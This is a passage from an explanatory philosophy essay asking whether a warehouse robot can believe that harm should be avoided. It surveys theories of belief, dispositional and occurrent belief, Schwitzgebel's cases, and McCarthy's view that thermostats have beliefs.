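# Can a robot believe that harm should be avoided? Dispositional belief, occurrent belief and the role of the designer

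## What it means to say that a robot believes something

Whether a machine can have beliefs is a question in the philosophy of mind, which studies what thoughts, wishes and feelings are. For example, a robot is carrying pallets around a warehouse when a crate slips from a high shelf above it. The robot rolls two metres to the left, and the crate breaks on the floor where the robot had been. A worker who saw this says that the robot believes that harm should be avoided.

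The remark raises three questions. The first is whether the robot believes anything at all. An automatic door also reacts to what is near it, and few people would credit the door with beliefs. The second is whether, if the robot does have beliefs, one of them is that harm should be avoided. Philosophers call this belief normative because it is about what ought to be done. A robot might believe that a crate is about to land without having any beliefs about what anybody ought to do. The third is whether the normative belief, if the robot has it, is its own and the reason it moved, or whether its designers' intention that it dodge falling objects already explains the movement.

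Someone who thinks that the robot believes nothing can stop there. Someone who grants it beliefs has granted the worker rather little so far.

### Belief and aboutness

In everyday English, "I believe" can signal firm faith or a touch of doubt, as the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as people's beliefs that they have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A report of a belief names a subject, an attitude and a proposition, which is roughly whatever the words after "that" express. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one worker may hope that a shelf will hold, while another doubts it and a third believes it.

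Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is meant to match the world, while a desire is meant to make the world match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains this difference in terms of truth and satisfaction. If the robot believes that the crate will land on it and the crate lands elsewhere, its belief was false. If it wants to stay intact and the crate flattens it, its desire is unsatisfied, but it need not have made a mistake.

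Philosophers call a belief dispositional (or standing) when a person holds it even while it is not in mind, as a sleeper still believes that fire burns. An occurrent belief is active at the moment, as when a cook touches a handle and judges that the pan is hot. The terms come from a wider distinction between what a thing is prone to do and what is happening to it now. Salt in a dry cupboard, for example, is soluble, though none of it is dissolving. The Stanford entry gives the example of a man named Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous even though the thought seldom crosses his mind. If the worker is right about the robot, it presumably believes "harm should be avoided" all day, even while charging, whereas "a crate is about to land here" would be active for a second or two. The distinction is harder to apply to forgetful people than these examples suggest.

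Beliefs also have intentionality, which means that they are about something, such as the mug. Intentionality does not require an intention to act, and a memory of one's grandmother has it too. It also differs from mere correlation. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *Three Views of Language*, imagined a bald head shiny enough to reflect parts of the room. The state of the head carries information about its surroundings, but nobody would call it a belief. Pavement is similar, since its temperature rises and falls with that of the air. So a change in the robot's camera when a crate falls is little evidence that the robot has a belief. A belief requires more than correlation, and the main theories of belief differ over what else it requires.

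### What three theories would look for

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions to act and react. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this is apt to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient; a host who keeps quiet about his beer to avoid sharing it still believes that it is there. In the warehouse robot, a dispositionalist would look for a similar pattern, such as keeping clear of leaning stacks, slowing down under overloaded shelves and reporting loose crates. Dispositionalists disagree about whether the pattern must also include feelings such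 as surprise. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls a dispositional theory wide if the pattern includes conscious experiences and narrow if it does not. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide, so on his view a robot that had all the other dispositions but felt nothing would be at most a borderline believer.

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, used in the way beliefs are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O, retrieves it when somebody asks what water consists of, and works out an answer from it. Storing the sentence is not enough. If a programmer had typed "harm should be avoided" as a comment in the warehouse robot's code, that would not give the robot the belief, because the running program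 ignores comments. A representationalist would look inside the robot for a state that stands for the falling crate and check whether the route planner uses it. To support the worker's whole remark, she would also have to find a state with the content that harm should be avoided, and it would have to play a part in the robot's decisions. That state need not be a sentence, since some representationalists think that beliefs are more like maps.

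Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour as rational ascribes to it. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett contrasted this way of predicting with two others, one based on the laws of physics and one based on what a thing's parts are for. An interpretationist would ask whether ascribing beliefs to a robot adds anything to those two methods. It adds nothing if a mechanic can predict the robot's every move from the rule "roll left when something moves overhead". But suppose that the robot's responses vary so much with circumstances that nobody could list them, and that "it thinks the crate will hit it" still predicts most of them. Then an interpretationist would say that the robot does think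 the crate will hit it, and on Dennett's view there is no further fact for the mechanic to discover.

Two people can therefore agree on everything the robot did and still disagree about whether what the worker said was true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in the older literature thermostats and chess computers mostly counted as literally having beliefs only on strongly dispositionalist views. Large language models, the programs behind present chatbots, may have representations complex enough to qualify on other theories too. Dispositionalists and representationalists disagree most clearly about a system that acts as if it believed something but stores no representation of it. Despite the similarity between the terms "dispositionalist" and "dispositional belief", a representationalist can also accept dispositional beliefs, and will say that the sleeper has a stored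 representation that is not in use.

### Stalnaker's paired definitions

A belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, and leaves it at home if she likes getting wet. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker therefore defines belief and desire in terms of each other, and Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality* sets out these definitions at length. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to do what would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to do what would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

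For the robot in the warehouse, wanting to stay intact means being disposed to move in ways that would keep it intact if it were right about the crate and the floor. Believing that the crate will hit it means being disposed to move in ways that would get it what it wants if the crate really were on its way. Under both definitions, the action only has to suit the world as the robot takes it to be, so the robot can be mistaken. If a chain stops the crate a metre above the robot, rolling left was unnecessary, but it would have kept the robot intact if the crate had fallen all the way.

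Even a simple machine could meet these definitions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on Stalnaker's theory a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, could have beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. The definitions also don't require the believer to judge anything. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, distinguishes belief as a disposition to act as if something were true from a richer kind that also involves a disposition to assent to it. A robot with no language could act as if the crate were about to hit it, but it would have no way to assent to that claim.

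Pettit also explains a drawback of the simpler notion. Stalnaker's version takes all of an agent's dispositions together, identifies the possible situations in which acting on them would best satisfy the agent's desires, and counts the agent as believing whatever is true in all of those situations. But the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible situation, so a robot that dodges a crate believes all of arithmetic. Stalnaker was aware of the problem and wrote a good deal in reply, but Stanley remains unconvinced. The problem matters little for beliefs about crates, but it could matter more for the worker's claim. If it is a necessary truth that harm should be avoided, then on this account every agent, even a vandal, already believes it, and the worker has said nothing specific about this robot.

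### One movement, several explanations

An observer can't tell what a robot believes from a single movement, because actions depend on both beliefs and desires, and different combinations can produce the same action. Suppose a robot rolls left as a crate falls toward it. It may have believed that the crate would hit it and wanted to stay intact. Or it may never have registered the crate, but believed that the floor to its left was clear and wanted to keep moving. It may also have believed that harm should be avoided and wanted to do whatever should be done. Or it may have had no beliefs at all, only a fixed reflex that turns its wheels left whenever something moves overhead.

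Observing more of the robot's behaviour helps us choose between rival explanations of it. The robot's desire stays the same from one occasion to the next while its beliefs change with what it senses, so the explanations begin to predict different behaviour.

| Situation | It tracks falling crates and wants to stay intact | It tracks clear floor and wants to keep moving | It has only the reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
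| Nothing falls; the floor to the left is clear | Stays where it is | Rolls left | Stays where it is |
| A crate falls towards the robot; the left is blocked and the right is clear | Rolls right | Rolls right | Drives into whatever is on its left |
| A crate falls towards the clear floor on the left | Stays where it is | Rolls left, into the crate's path | Rolls left, into the crate's path |

If a robot behaves in all three situations as the column on staying intact predicts, an observer has decent grounds for preferring that explanation. The grounds are not conclusive, because an engineer could write a longer reflex that covers these three cases, and the observer would then have to try a fourth.

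Some rival explanations of behaviour can't be ruled out by any amount of observation. *Three Views of Language* reproduces Stalnaker's example of Mary, who plays her cello badly at three in the morning. The obvious explanation is that she wants her neighbour Fred to suffer and believes that the noise will make him suffer. If we replace Fred with Albert in all her desires and beliefs, the new explanation predicts exactly the same playing. Similarly, one could suppose that the robot in the warehouse believes that the crate will hit a different robot, parked in another city, and that turning its own wheels will save that robot.

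Stalnaker's solution is that a belief is, roughly, about whatever would cause the believer to be in that state under ideal conditions. Crates falling in this warehouse cause the robot's state, and nothing that happens to the distant robot does. This rules out the absurd explanation, but it raises what *Three Views of Language* calls the conjunction problem. Even under ideal conditions, the robot registers the crate partly because the crate is falling and partly because the robot's lens is clean. The theory then seems to imply that whenever the robot believes something about a crate, it also believes that its lens is clean. A defender cannot simply rule out beliefs about lenses, since a robot that inspects its own camera might have a real belief about its lens.

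Machine learning has a related formal problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether we can infer what an agent wants from what it does when we don't know how rational it is. The paper treats the agent's policy (its way of acting across situations) as the joint product of a planning method and a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. It shows that a policy does not split uniquely into these two parts, and that a preference for simple explanations does not reliably identify the true split. In the warehouse, for example, a robot that wanted to be crushed but always chose the worst available means to its ends would dodge crates as reliably as one that wanted to stay intact and chose well.

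Observers dismiss the robot with a death wish because they assume that a robot pursues what it wants in a fairly sensible way. The table depends on that assumption. Interpretationism openly does too, since interpretationists look for the best interpretation of behaviour as rational. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, both accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which one gives the system's real beliefs. A representationalist would instead keep looking for the answer inside the machine.

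### The designer view

Each of these explanations starts from something in the robot, even if it is only a reflex. On the designer view, the designers' intentions fully explain the robot's behavior, without appeal to any mental states of its own. The robot gets out of the way of falling objects because its designers wanted a machine that does this and built one.

The view can be a claim about performance, meaning or causes. The performance claim is that the designers do the dodging by means of the robot, just as a person who sets a trap catches the mouse. The meaning claim is that the robot's inner states are about crates only because the designers gave them that role, much as a mapmaker decides that blue stands for water. The causal claim is that the falling crate merely triggers the movement, while the designers' decision to build a robot that responds to falling crates in this way explains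 it. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. For instance, the robot might do its own dodging even though its inner states get their meaning from its designers.

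## Dispositional and occurrent belief in people

We need to know what beliefs explain before we can say whether a robot's own belief explains anything that its designers' intentions don't. It makes sense to start with people, since almost everyone agrees that people have beliefs.

A sleeping nurse still believes that mixing bleach with ammonia produces a poisonous gas. The philosopher H. H. Price argued in his Gifford Lectures that even people who regard believing as a mental act must admit that we often use the word "believe" for standing beliefs like hers.

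A mechanic absorbed in a telephone call believes that the inspection pit in the garage floor is open. He isn't thinking about the pit, but he would say at once that it was open if somebody asked, and he walks around it while he talks. Like the nurse, he doesn't have his belief in mind, but unlike hers, it seems to be guiding what he does. "Occurrent" could therefore mean either "conscious" or "at work", and philosophers who argue about occurrent belief don't always mean the same thing by it.

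### Beliefs and readiness to believe

In Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), a dispositional belief is one that a person already has and can call to mind, as most adults can recall that seven eights are fifty-six. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. Hardly anyone has ever thought about the number 8,412,907, for example, but anyone who looks at its last digit will agree that it is odd. Audi's distinction allows us to say that they didn't already believe this, because they had to work it out, however quickly, and formed the belief only then.

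Other philosophers count more things as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it seems natural to credit someone who knows that there are eight planets with believing that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every higher number. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls such beliefs tacit, and its example is the belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. On this view a person tacitly believes whatever follows quickly and easily from things she explicitly believes. But speed is a matter of degree, so the view gives no obvious point at which a conclusion takes too long to count as a belief. It takes an instant to see that 8,412,907 is odd and a few seconds to find that its digits add up to 31, and most people would need a pencil to establish that 7 does not divide it. Audi's line is clearer, but it may be hard to draw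 in a theory that looks only at outward behaviour, because someone who recalls an answer and someone who works it out in an instant behave alike.

The distinction matters when we explain what people do. Suppose a man has never considered whether one should warn strangers about wet paint, but agrees that one should as soon as a friend asks. If he formed the belief only then, it can't be the reason he warned a stranger a week earlier. He may have seen that her coat was about to touch the wall and not wanted it ruined.

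### Juliet and Ben

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes people whose conduct does not match what they sincerely say. One of them, Juliet, is a philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the Black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white or Asian student, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence before a Black applicant strikes her as intelligent. She may know all this about herself and want to change.

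In a more ordinary case, Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work will close for a month, and he realises at once that he will have to drive a different way. The next morning he heads for the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the morning after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the cleaners.

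In both cases Schwitzgebel separates judgment from belief. A judgment, in his sense, is the event of affirming something or taking it to be true. Juliet judges that the races are equally intelligent whenever she thinks about it, and Ben judged that the bridge was closed when he read the email. Whether they believe these things depends on how they are generally disposed to act and react, and their dispositions are divided. Juliet is somewhere between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent, and Ben is in the same position about the bridge being closed.

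Someone can be in between believing and not believing something without being unsure about it. Juliet may be extremely confident that the races are equal, and ready to bet on it at longer odds than someone who has none of her biases. Schwitzgebel compares her to his computer, which is mostly stable but tends to be unstable just after a print job. He can call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, somebody predicting what Juliet will say in a debate can say that she believes in racial equality, and two Black students whom she has treated unfairly can say that she doesn't. A careful answer to the general question of whether she believes in it would describe when she responds one way and when she responds the other.

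Several philosophers whom Schwitzgebel discusses would give a simpler answer. Aaron Zimmerman holds that Juliet does believe in equality and that something less than belief produces her other reactions. He argues that it would be odd to call her ignorant of the truth or to try to reform her with more arguments. Tamar Gendler agrees that Juliet believes in equality, and calls her automatic, habitual responses "aliefs". She argues that beliefs change with the evidence while aliefs change with habit. Schwitzgebel doubts that the distinction is so neat. Juliet's egalitarian judgment is bound up with her politics, so contrary evidence might not easily change it, and habits often do adjust to the facts. When he starts parking in a new lot, for example, he soon walks out of his office in the new direction without thinking about it.

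Judging Juliet's beliefs by her words rather than her conduct is a version of what Marley-Payne calls intellectualism in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. One motive for intellectualism is the thought that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to count. Marley-Payne argues that this reasoning is mistaken. The mechanic's detour suggests why someone might agree, since walking around a pit in the middle of a conversation seems intelligent.

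David Hunter instead ascribes to Juliet the racist belief that her daily behaviour reflects, though she rejects it and wishes she did not have it. But Hunter defines believing something as being disposed to act and react as if it were true, and many of Juliet's actions, including her arguments, fit the belief that the races are equally intelligent. Brie Gertler suggests that Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Schwitzgebel replies that this is clear only once we add in which respects she acts as if each were true, and that these details then provide all the information. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that she switches between the two beliefs, but then it is hard to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race.

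Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his argument is pragmatic. He thinks if we treat a gap between judgment and conduct as an exception, we will too easily assume that we live by the values we profess. This is a good reason to pay attention to the gap, but a philosopher who thinks there is a plain fact about what Juliet believes can agree and still reject his theory.

Ben's case suits such a philosopher better than Juliet's. Apart from a habit of driving that way, he seems to have no inclination to treat the bridge as open. A representationalist can say that Ben has a stored representation of the closure but fails to retrieve it, and so has believed all along that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel would answer that, for most representationalists too, a stored representation has to play the role of a belief, and that Ben's plays only part of it. A role can be partly filled, although talk of "belief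 boxes" and "memory stores" makes belief sound like a yes-or-no matter.

Many philosophers hold that whoever knows something believes it. This is a problem for denying that Ben fully believes what he read, because he could naturally say afterwards, "I knew the bridge was closed". Schwitzgebel gives up the principle. He suggests that knowledge may be something like a capacity and belief something like a tendency, so that a person can have the first without the second, as a juggler may know how to keep six balls in the air and still usually drop them. Defenders of the principle can reply that a person believes whatever information is available to her mind, even if she fails to use it. By that standard, Ben believes that the bridge is closed while he is driving towards it. This reply keeps the principle that knowledge requires belief, but we can't predict much about which way Ben will turn from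 a belief of that kind.

### Dispositions to feel and infer

The verdict on Juliet depends on counting her surprise and her assumptions about students as well as her grading. Schwitzgebel explains why they count in his 2002 account of belief. Each belief has a "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. Similarly, we expect a hot-tempered person to respond angrily to small provocations and to cool off slowly, and there is nothing more to being hot-tempered than fitting that description well enough. On this account, to believe something is to fit the stereotype for that belief to a degree and in respects that are appropriate to the context.

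Besides behavioural dispositions, the stereotype includes phenomenal dispositions, to have conscious experiences, and cognitive ones, such as dispositions to draw conclusions or acquire new desires. Some dispositions combine these kinds, as when someone anxiously searches the fridge because the beer seems to have run out.

Inner dispositions help explain the beliefs of people who have reason to hide what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but doesn't say so, and may act like a loyal citizen. A theory that counts only outward behaviour has to appeal to what he would say if the political climate changed. If feelings and inferences count too, we can also point to the disapproval he feels now and to what he says to himself.

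His silence doesn't count against his belief, just as the stingy host's silence about his beer doesn't count against the host's, because each has an excuse. But without some limit on excuses, we could defend ascribing any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel offers no exact rule and doubts that there is one, but he says it matters how wide a range of circumstances the failure to show the belief covers and how important those circumstances are. The comparison below includes Gendler's example of a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground.

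| Person and claim | What they say | What they do | What they infer | What they feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet: the races are equally intelligent | Agrees, and argues for it | Grades with a bias | Needs more evidence of a Black applicant's ability | Is more surprised by a Black student's good work |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | Agrees when reminded | Drives towards it | Doesn't work out that he needs extra time | Has no sense of a mistake until he sees the bridge |
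| The man on the glass floor: it will hold him | Agrees | Stands on it | Draws the usual conclusions about solid floors | Trembles |

Schwitzgebel has no doubt that the man on the glass floor believes it will hold him. The man's trembling is a narrow departure from the stereotype, while Juliet's reactions depart from it more widely. They occur in her dealings with students, applicants and strangers, and they affect her conclusions as well as her feelings.

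### Are there any occurrent beliefs?

So far, this report has used "judgment" for what many philosophers call "occurrent belief". Schwitzgebel thinks there are no occurrent beliefs. He begins with grammar. We say that Corina runs a six-minute mile, which describes a disposition, and that she is running one now, which describes an event. We also say that Armando believes that New York may not exist in two hundred years, but nobody says that he "is believing" it. More importantly, Corina stops running at the end of her workout, but Armando doesn't stop believing when he turns to other things. If believing were a disposition to have brief episodes of belief, there should be some sense in which he stops.

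He mainly objects that the term "occurrent belief" sounds like a kind of belief, and so implies that anyone who has an occurrent belief in something believes it. Juliet's judgments about race would then settle what she believes. He compares the mistake to calling every breakage "occurrent fragility", when some things that break are not fragile.

Stratman (2022), in *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, reaches the same conclusion by considering how things persist through time. He distinguishes things that unfold in stages, such as a football match, from things that endure, which are wholly present at every moment they exist. He argues that a mental state is a belief only if it can endure beyond the person's initial experience of judging, and that no supposed occurrent belief can do this.

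A belief only has to be able to endure, so it can be very brief. Schwitzgebel considers a driver who registers a red car on her right and forgets it a few seconds later. For those seconds her dispositions may all be in line with there being a car there, so perhaps she briefly believes it. He hesitates over a similar case, in which he meets a man named Jerry at a party and will forget the name within a minute. Whether he would know who the man was if someone asked him in the hotel lobby depends on how we imagine the case. He would if we imagine the name still fresh in his mind, and he wouldn't if we imagine his mind as it usually is. A belief can be short-lived without being occurrent, just as a twig can be fragile only while it is frozen, even if nothing breaks it.

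The dispute is also about consciousness. In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane emphasises how different thoughts are from sensory experiences, although we call both conscious. He argues that beliefs themselves are never conscious. When the cook touches the handle and thinks "that's hot", she makes a conscious judgment with the same content as her belief. In Crane's view, the judgment can't be the belief itself, because a single state can't be both the event in her mind now and the unconscious state that remains when she thinks of something else. David Pitt holds instead that beliefs are essentially conscious. *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* rejects both positions. It offers a model of how belief states could take part in the stream of consciousness and argues, along lines that go back to Freud, that some beliefs are both occurrent and unconscious.

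That combination sounds strange only if "occurrent" means "conscious". Gary Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states, meaning that their own neural properties are fluctuating markedly. On a rival account, a state is occurrent when it is causally interacting with other mental states, or with the processes that handle perception and movement. Either way, the mechanic's belief about the pit could be occurrent while he is attending to the telephone.

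This disagreement is partly about words. Everyone involved accepts that something happens in the cook when she touches the handle, but they differ over whether to call it a belief or an expression of one. The disagreement also depends on the theory of belief. A representationalist can naturally call a stored representation an "occurrent belief" while it is in use, but a strict dispositionalist can't, because on that view a belief is a pattern of dispositions and a thought can at most manifest the pattern.

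### Which kind explains an action?

If beliefs are purely dispositional, they may seem unable to cause anything. *Occurrent Belief* (1980), a dissertation written at the University of Illinois at Chicago, argues that an event is an action because it is caused by a wish or intention together with a belief, and that only events can be causes. On the dispositional theory, a belief is a state and not an event, so it cannot help to cause an action, and the usual explanation of what people do fails. But returning to the older view of belief as a present event would leave the sleeping nurse with no beliefs. The dissertation proposes that believing is an extended event. Attending to something causes a person to encode information, which causes her to acquire a disposition that shows itself in many ways.

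The timing of the event is a problem for this solution. Ben attended to the email and encoded its contents the day before his first mistake, but this did not get him to turn off the road the next morning. The premise that only events are causes is also questionable. Ice on a road is a condition, and people mean it literally when they say it caused a crash, even though the crash happened when it did because a driver braked.

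Suppose that Ben's neighbour Inés read the same email and took the other road. Her standing belief that the bridge is closed best explains why she takes that road all month. But it is a poor explanation of why she turned off this morning and Ben did not, because he had the same information. Inés used that information as she reached the turning, and Ben didn't.

A critic may say that the standing belief explains nothing, even about the month. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. If believing that the bridge is closed is just being disposed to take the other road, then "she took it because she believes the bridge is closed" seems as uninformative as the doctor's answer.

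But "the glass broke because it was fragile" is informative because, as Schwitzgebel's remark about breakage implies, things that aren't fragile can break too. A thick beer mug will break if someone hits it with a hammer. Calling the glass fragile implies that a light knock was enough, and that similar knocks would have broken it on other days. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), accepted explanations like this one without treating the brittleness of glass as a further cause beside the stone that struck it. Realists about dispositions go further and say that something in the glass makes it fragile, such as the way its molecules hold together. On their view, a speaker who mentions the fragility is pointing to that structure, even if they know no chemistry.

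A belief also explains more than the doctor's sleep-inducing power, because it can show itself in many ways and the power does only one thing. Ryle's example is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin, which makes a person apt to skate warily, warn others, shudder and imagine disasters. In *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures, Price adds that inaction can also show a belief. If Inés turned off because she believes that the bridge is closed, we can expect her to leave home earlier and warn a visitor, and not to arrange to meet anyone on the far side at short notice. None of that would follow if she had turned off to buy bread. A belief explains a single act by connecting it with many others, so Molière's joke becomes fairer as the number of those other acts falls.

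### Two tests

One test of whether a belief lies behind an action is therefore breadth. We vary the situation and see whether the person still acts as if the claim were true and draws the conclusions that follow from it. Someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's account will also look for the right feelings. A single failure need not matter, particularly if the person has a good excuse. Because the test concerns a range of situations rather than a length of time, a driver could pass it for the few seconds in which she registers the red car.

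The other test keeps the situation the same and changes the state, to see whether an active state made a difference at the moment of action. If Ben's wife telephones as he nears the turning and mentions the bridge, he turns off; on mornings when she doesn't, he drives on. So on the day she calls, his awareness of the closure changes his route. A thought can also be present and make no difference. A driver who turns off every morning to buy bread may think about the bridge as she turns, but she would have turned anyway. The comparison can mislead if there is a backup. If Inés had a navigation system that would have told her to turn when she forgot, taking away her memory would leave her route unchanged, even though her memory guided her. One would have to trace what actually led to the turn to discover this.

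A person can pass either test and fail the other. When Juliet speaks up for racial equality in a seminar, her judgment is active and it is why she speaks, but her dispositions during the rest of the week are too mixed to pass the test of breadth. The sleeping nurse's belief about bleach and ammonia easily passes the test of breadth, but it doesn't affect anything she does while she sleeps.

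## A thermostat and a chess program: beliefs without stored sentences

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", maintained that thermostats have beliefs. Unlike Juliet, who can argue for racial equality, or Ben, who can repeat what the email said about the bridge, a thermostat has no words and contains no stored sentence about the temperature.

### McCarthy's thermostat

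In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy describes a thermostat that switches the heating off when the room is a degree warmer than the setting, switches it on when the room is a degree colder, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. He also ascribes one goal, that the room should be all right. The thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. (Anyone who looks up the paper should use McCarthy's own text file and not the Stanford memo. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) explained that his secretary had printed the memo from the wrong file, which contained a false start.)

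The sentence "The room is too cold" has a grammatical structure, but McCarthy considers this structure part of our language, not the thermostat's. He doesn't think the thermostat understands the concept of being too cold. We choose a sentence to describe its state, much as we do when we say what a dog believes.

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because anyone can understand the device without doing so. He chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy, and partly because the device's simplicity makes it clear what the ascription involves. McCarthy (1983), in *The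 Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, compares the thermostat to the number 1 and a stone, which has no beliefs, to 0. If every set had one member, nobody would bother with numbers, but a theory of numbers still has to include 1.

Talk of beliefs becomes more useful when several devices interact. Once, when it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, the obvious explanations were that the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or that the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. In fact, neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but failed because a valve was stuck.

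McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because a repairer would then know to look for the fault elsewhere. Similarly, if the warehouse robot's wheels jam as a crate falls towards it, an engineer might say that the robot knew about the crate but couldn't move. McCarthy therefore prefers to define beliefs by a machine's internal state. He thinks definitions based on behaviour are awkward because one mental quality can keep another from showing. For example, he might think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

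### Two ways to define belief

McCarthy thought the usual methods of definition were too weak for words like "belief", and he proposed two others. One, definition relative to an approximate theory, gives a concept a meaning only within that theory, and no more precision than the theory has. In his example, a ski instructor says a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. A second instructor blames the way the pupil distributed his weight. After watching a film of the fall, they agree the first was right. They can settle the matter without imagining a whole alternative world in which the pupil's knees were bent, because they share a rough theory of skiing.

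In the formal version, a detailed theory *T* describes the state *s* of a system, which for a robot might include every voltage in its circuits. An approximate theory *T′* has a simpler state *s′*, which might include only what the robot believes and wants. The two are related as follows:

∀*s* (atp(*s*, *T′*) ⊃ ∃*s′* corr(*s*, *s′*))

Each detailed state to which the approximate theory applies has a corresponding approximate state. The approximate theory may also contain quantities that have no natural counterpart in the detailed theory, perhaps including whether the robot moved deliberately.

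McCarthy needs such theories because he wants to call an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To evaluate that claim, we must change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Suppose *u* equals *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. If all three variables are 1, then within the theory *u* would have been 5 if *x* had been 2. In the world, changing *x* might have changed *y* as well. For the robot, *x* could be its belief about the crate, *y* its belief about the floor, and *z* its desire to stay intact. "It wouldn't have moved if it hadn't believed the crate was coming" then means that changing *x* alone would have kept it still. That change need not correspond to any single rearrangement of the voltages.

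McCarthy suggests that a belief of the form "I should do X now" sets off every action, and that the action is free if the machine would not have done it had it believed "I shouldn't do X now". On this account, the warehouse robot believes, as it starts to roll, that it should roll left now, which is a far narrower belief than the one the worker ascribed to it.

McCarthy calls his other method second-order structural definition. For a single machine, we could write a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine believes the sentence *p* in state *s*. The thermostat's predicate would take three lines. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one such predicate that would work for every machine in every environment. He instead proposed a standard for judging predicates, β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which is true when *B* is a good way of ascribing beliefs to machine *M* in world *W*.

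A good belief predicate ascribes beliefs that are mostly consistent and include the obvious consequences of some of the others. These beliefs should change sensibly as information comes in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them unless we have reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying. The predicate should ascribe no more beliefs than it needs to. McCarthy says that a machine believes something if every reasonably good predicate ascribes that belief to it. The thermostat meets these criteria fairly well. Its beliefs come from observation, don't conflict, and lead to actions that suit its goal, although it does no reasoning.

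McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs counts against the worker. Under one predicate, the warehouse robot might have beliefs about crates and floors and the goal of staying intact. Under another, it might also have the belief that harm should be avoided. If both account for everything the robot does, McCarthy's standard favours the first. The worker would need to find behaviour that the first predicate doesn't explain, such as the robot blocking a runaway trolley heading for a stranger.

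This method would have a problem if two very different predicates met the standard equally well. McCarthy compares it to codebreaking, where people rarely prove that their solution is the only one but almost never find a second unless the message is very short. In his letter to Dennett, he adds that rival interpretations of a machine arise only when the problem has some symmetry, and that reasonably elaborate robots will have just one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planning methods and reward functions does not seem to refute him, because the robot that wants to be crushed and always chooses badly fails his requirement that machines do what they believe will achieve their goals. Still, McCarthy offers an analogy, not a proof, and it works only if we already assume that the robot is fairly rational.

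### Has the theory lost its subject?

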